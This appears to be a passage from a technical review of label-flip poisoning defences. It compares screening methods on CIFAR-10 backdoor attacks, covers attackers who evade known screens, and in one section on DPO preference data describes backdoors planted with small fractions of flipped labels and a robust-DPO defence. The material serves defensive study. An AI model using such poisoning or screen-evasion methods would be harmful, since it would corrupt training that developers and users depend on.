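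AUROC was misleading too. These are the results for the dog attack when every method used DINOv2 features and deleted the same number of pictures. The similarity-weighted neighbour check accounts for how close each neighbour is.

| Method | AUROC | AUPRC | Attack success after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbour check | 0.967 | 0.348 | 53.6% |
| Neighbour check, similarity-weighted | 0.971 | 0.424 | 56.9% |
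| Confident learning | 0.959 | 0.353 | 67.3% |
| Class-average check, plain averages | 0.951 | 0.673 | 23.0% |
| Class-average check, trimmed averages | 0.951 | 0.727 | 25.7% |

A defender who chose by AUROC would pick one of the first three rows and face at least twice the attack success of the last two. The defender deletes only the top 5 or 6% of the ranking, and AUROC is a poor measure of accuracy there, as it is with rare accidental errors. AUPRC correctly separates the first three rows from the last two.

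Dey and Islam also argue that a check with a better AUPRC can still produce a worse model. They cite the similarity-weighted check, which had a higher AUPRC than the plain neighbour check but left the attack slightly stronger, and the trimmed averages, where the same happened. These differences are about 3 points and could be due to chance, since the success rate had a standard deviation of 2.5 points across their three retraining runs with trimmed averages. The case of the similarity-weighted check is a little more convincing because it also did slightly worse in the truck attack, at 11.4% against 8.6%. The evidence that AUROC fails is much stronger, because the gap between confident learning and the class-average check is over 40 points.

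### When the attacker knows the screen

Dey and Islam also tested an attacker who, unlike the earlier ones, takes the defence into account. This attacker has the defender's encoder and scoring code and uses only label flips that the code would not flag.

On the dogs, the class-average check found 1.4% of the flips designed to evade it. The neighbour check found 58.5% of the same flips, although it had been the weaker method against the ordinary attack. This reversal is not very surprising, since the attacker was trying to avoid only the class-average check. It is fairer to compare how many flips could pass each check at the same level of strictness, which was 579 for the class-average check and 5 for the neighbour check.

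It might seem that a defender could surprise such an attacker by switching to the other check. In a further test, each defender deleted 5% of the data, and switching made little difference:

| The attacker avoids | Success after deletion by the neighbour check | Success after deletion by the class-average check |
|---|---|---|
| Neighbour check | 13.8% | 15.8% |
| Class-average check | 22.2% | 24.2% |

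The neighbour check caught 45% of the flips aimed at the class-average check, while the class-average check caught 28%. The resulting networks differed by 2 points, which is too small to distinguish from chance with three runs. Dey and Islam conclude that beyond some point, catching more flips no longer reduces the attack's success.

Three of the four success rates in this table are below the 23.0% to 67.3% that remained after screening the ordinary attack, and the fourth is close to the bottom of that range. Deletion lowered these rates by only 4 to 5 points, so without it the evasive attacks must have succeeded on roughly 18 to 29% of triggered dogs, compared with 94.7% for the unrestricted attack. Having to evade the screen therefore reduced the attacker's success far more than the deletions did, so a screen can be worth running even if it catches few flips. But this attacker could choose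 only which labels to flip, not what to change them to, and a more capable one might evade the screen with a smaller drop in success.

### Counting the flips that would go unnoticed

How much room an attacker has depends on the two classes. Dey and Islam measure it by counting the pictures of one class that would pass the neighbour check with the label of another. They call this count the stealthy-flip pool. With 20 neighbours, a dog belongs to the pool for "cat" if at least ten of its neighbours have the label "cat". Here are three invented dogs:

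| Neighbours labelled "dog" | Neighbours labelled "cat" | Disagreement if labelled "dog" | Disagreement if labelled "cat" | In the pool? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 2 | 10% | 90% | no |
| 10 | 10 | 50% | 50% | yes |
| 7 | 13 | 65% | 35% | yes |

For the third dog, the check would flag the correct label and accept the wrong one. A stricter cut-off would not help, because the check would flag the correct label of such a picture before the wrong one.

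Dey and Islam computed the pool for all 90 ordered pairs of CIFAR-10 classes and ran the attack on four of them. Each class has 5,000 training pictures. The last column shows the success rate after they deleted the pictures flagged by the class-average check and retrained:

| Attack | Pool | AUPRC | Success without a defence | Success after deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truck to deer | 0 | 0.976 | 99.7% | 0.2% |
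| Car to truck | 72 | 0.789 | 99.4% | 24.6% |
| Cat to dog | 82 | 0.786 | 94.4% | 24.4% |
| Dog to cat | 265 | 0.727 | 94.7% | 24.3% |

No truck in the training set has mostly deer as neighbours, so every label flipped from "truck" to "deer" stands out. When the attacker had to keep the neighbours' disagreement at or below 90%, a very lenient limit, the truck attack's success rate fell from 99.9% to 1.7%.

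Larger pools made the flips harder to find, but the success rate after deletion was nearly the same for pools of 72 and 265. The count therefore indicates at most whether an attacker has any options at all. Even for that the evidence is thin, because the test included only one of the 29 pairs, out of 90, that have an empty pool. The count is also too low when many flips lie close together, because they support each other.

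Using the pool to measure risk requires correct labels for the neighbours, and a defender who had those would not need a screen. For this reason, Dey and Islam say the pool is not a screening tool. A team could compute a rough count from a trusted older version of its dataset or from a large sample that people have checked. It is an open question whether a count computed from the suspect labels themselves would still be useful.

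### How far the audit's results carry

All these results come from one dataset, one network design, one trigger and one number of flips. Dey and Islam also tried a second trigger, a small patch in one corner of the picture instead of all four. That attack succeeded only 32% of the time, against 99.9% in the original publication, and they drew no conclusions about defences from it.

The choice of DINOv2 may matter even more. It was trained on web pictures that resemble CIFAR-10, and a simple nearest-neighbour vote on its features classifies 96.3% of CIFAR-10 pictures correctly. Medical scans or satellite images may not form such clear groups. Planted labels can't affect an encoder that has never seen the dataset's labels, but the encoder must also separate the classes well. This experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement would remain with unfamiliar kinds of pictures.

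The experiments tested only the deletion of suspicious pictures. Relabelling them or giving them less weight might work better, especially since catching more flipped labels stopped helping.

### Planted flips in preference pairs

Preference data are an obvious target because they come from large numbers of annotators or users. According to *SAFER* (2025), earlier research planted backdoors in models tuned with DPO by making 0.5% of the preference data malicious. Other work manipulated models by flipping only 0.3% of the preference labels, which would be 480 flips in a set of 160,000 pairs. The survey *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025) reports that larger models are not inherently more resistant to poisoning and often generalise the planted behaviour more strongly.

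The preference-data studies described earlier used much easier flips, which were either random or selected by general properties of the pairs, such as the margin. None tested flips chosen to produce a particular behaviour, so it appears to be unknown how many of those a reward margin would reveal. The results on random flips give little reason for optimism, because RW-DPO found only about 31% of them.

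*Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) proposes a defence that avoids the problem by measuring how much damage flipping each pair's label could do, rather than looking for flips. The paper studies a simplified language model that scores a response by a weighted sum of its features. If v is the difference between the feature vectors of the two responses, flipping the label changes the pair's gradient by exactly βv, whatever the current weights are. The length of βv therefore measures the potential harm. It can be computed before training and is the same whether or not the label has already been flipped.

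Suppose β = 0.1 and the two responses in a pair have the features (0.8, 0.6) and (0, 1). Their difference is (0.8, −0.4), which gives an impact score of 0.089. A second pair, with the features (0.8, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.8), has a score of only 0.028. Flipping the first pair's label could do about three times as much damage.

The basic method removes the K pairs with the highest scores, where K is an upper limit on the number of flips that the defender has to supply. If N is the total number of pairs and δ the highest score among those that remain, the surviving flips can shift the average gradient by at most

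Kδ / (N − K).

With 20,000 pairs, 200 flips and δ = 0.05, trimming limits the shift to about 0.0005. Without trimming, 200 flips in pairs with the highest possible score of 0.2 could cause a shift of 0.002. A gentler version reduces the weight of high-scoring pairs instead of removing them.

The guarantee depends on removing K pairs, even when nobody has attacked the data. The method removes the pairs whose responses differ most, which may also be the clearest and most useful ones. In experiments that included HH-RLHF and UltraFeedback, Yang and colleagues report that removal helped most when the flips were concentrated in high-impact pairs. Their proofs cover only the simplified model, and they describe their tests on small nonlinear models as preliminary. The method also doesn't produce a list of suspicious labels, so a developer cannot use it to determine whether an attack took place.

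### What a defender can do

Counting and sampling the labels in each class is the easiest precaution, and it would have exposed the dog attack. Of the 1,500 flips, 1,499 changed a label to "cat" and 1,416 were on pictures of dogs. The altered dataset has about 6,500 pictures labelled "cat" and 3,600 labelled "dog", where the original has 5,000 of each. About 23% of the "cat" labels are wrong, so a person checking 50 of them would expect to find 11 or 12 errors. In the truck attack, about 20% of the "deer" labels are wrong. The overall error rate of 3% does not show this concentration. The check would be weaker if the classes were naturally uneven or the attacker needed fewer flips.

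An automatic screen should use features from an encoder that has never seen the suspect labels. This measure has the best experimental support of those discussed here, at least for ordinary photographs. A team can first use a small trusted sample of its own data to check whether the encoder separates the classes. If the neighbours of a correctly labelled scan often belong to other classes, the screen will produce many false alarms and an attacker will be able to place many wrong labels undetected.

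Repeated annotation limits what a single dishonest annotator can do. Suppose an attacker controls 3% of the annotators, and each picture gets the majority label from three annotators chosen at random. The attacker then controls the label on only 0.26% of the pictures, or about 130 out of 50,000, and cannot choose which ones. With one annotator per picture, it would be 1,500. Labelling everything three times is expensive, so it makes sense to start with pictures whose neighbours have mixed labels, where a planted error is hardest to detect by geometry. Trusted staff should label those, since the original annotators may include the attacker.

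Recording who supplied each label lets a team look for errors with a common source, even if they are scattered across the feature space. Suppose 100 annotators each label 500 pictures, and five of them flip 1,500 labels between them. Checking 20 random labels from each annotator takes 2,000 checks and would find about 12 errors for each of the five. If the attacker instead spread the flips evenly over 60 accounts, each account would have about one error in 20 labels, and nobody could tell it from that of a slightly careless annotator. The records also let the team remove everything from an account once it has found one clear case. These calculations show what annotation rules could achieve in principle and are not results from a real attack.

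Retraining on the screened data can show whether the attack still works, which a detection score can't, but a defender who doesn't know the trigger cannot measure the attack's success directly. Accuracy on normal pictures is a poor substitute. In the dog attack, it was 89.3% without a defence and 89.1% after SPECTRE's deletions, although the attack's success rate had fallen from 94.7% to 51.3%. A team can instead rehearse on a benchmark dataset with a published set of planted flips and a known trigger. It can run its own screen, retrain and count how many triggered pictures still get the wrong class. Dey and Islam have released their code and three of their four label sets, including the one for trucks and deer. The rehearsal should also include a pair of similar classes, such as cats and dogs, because flipped labels are easier to detect between classes as different as trucks and deer.
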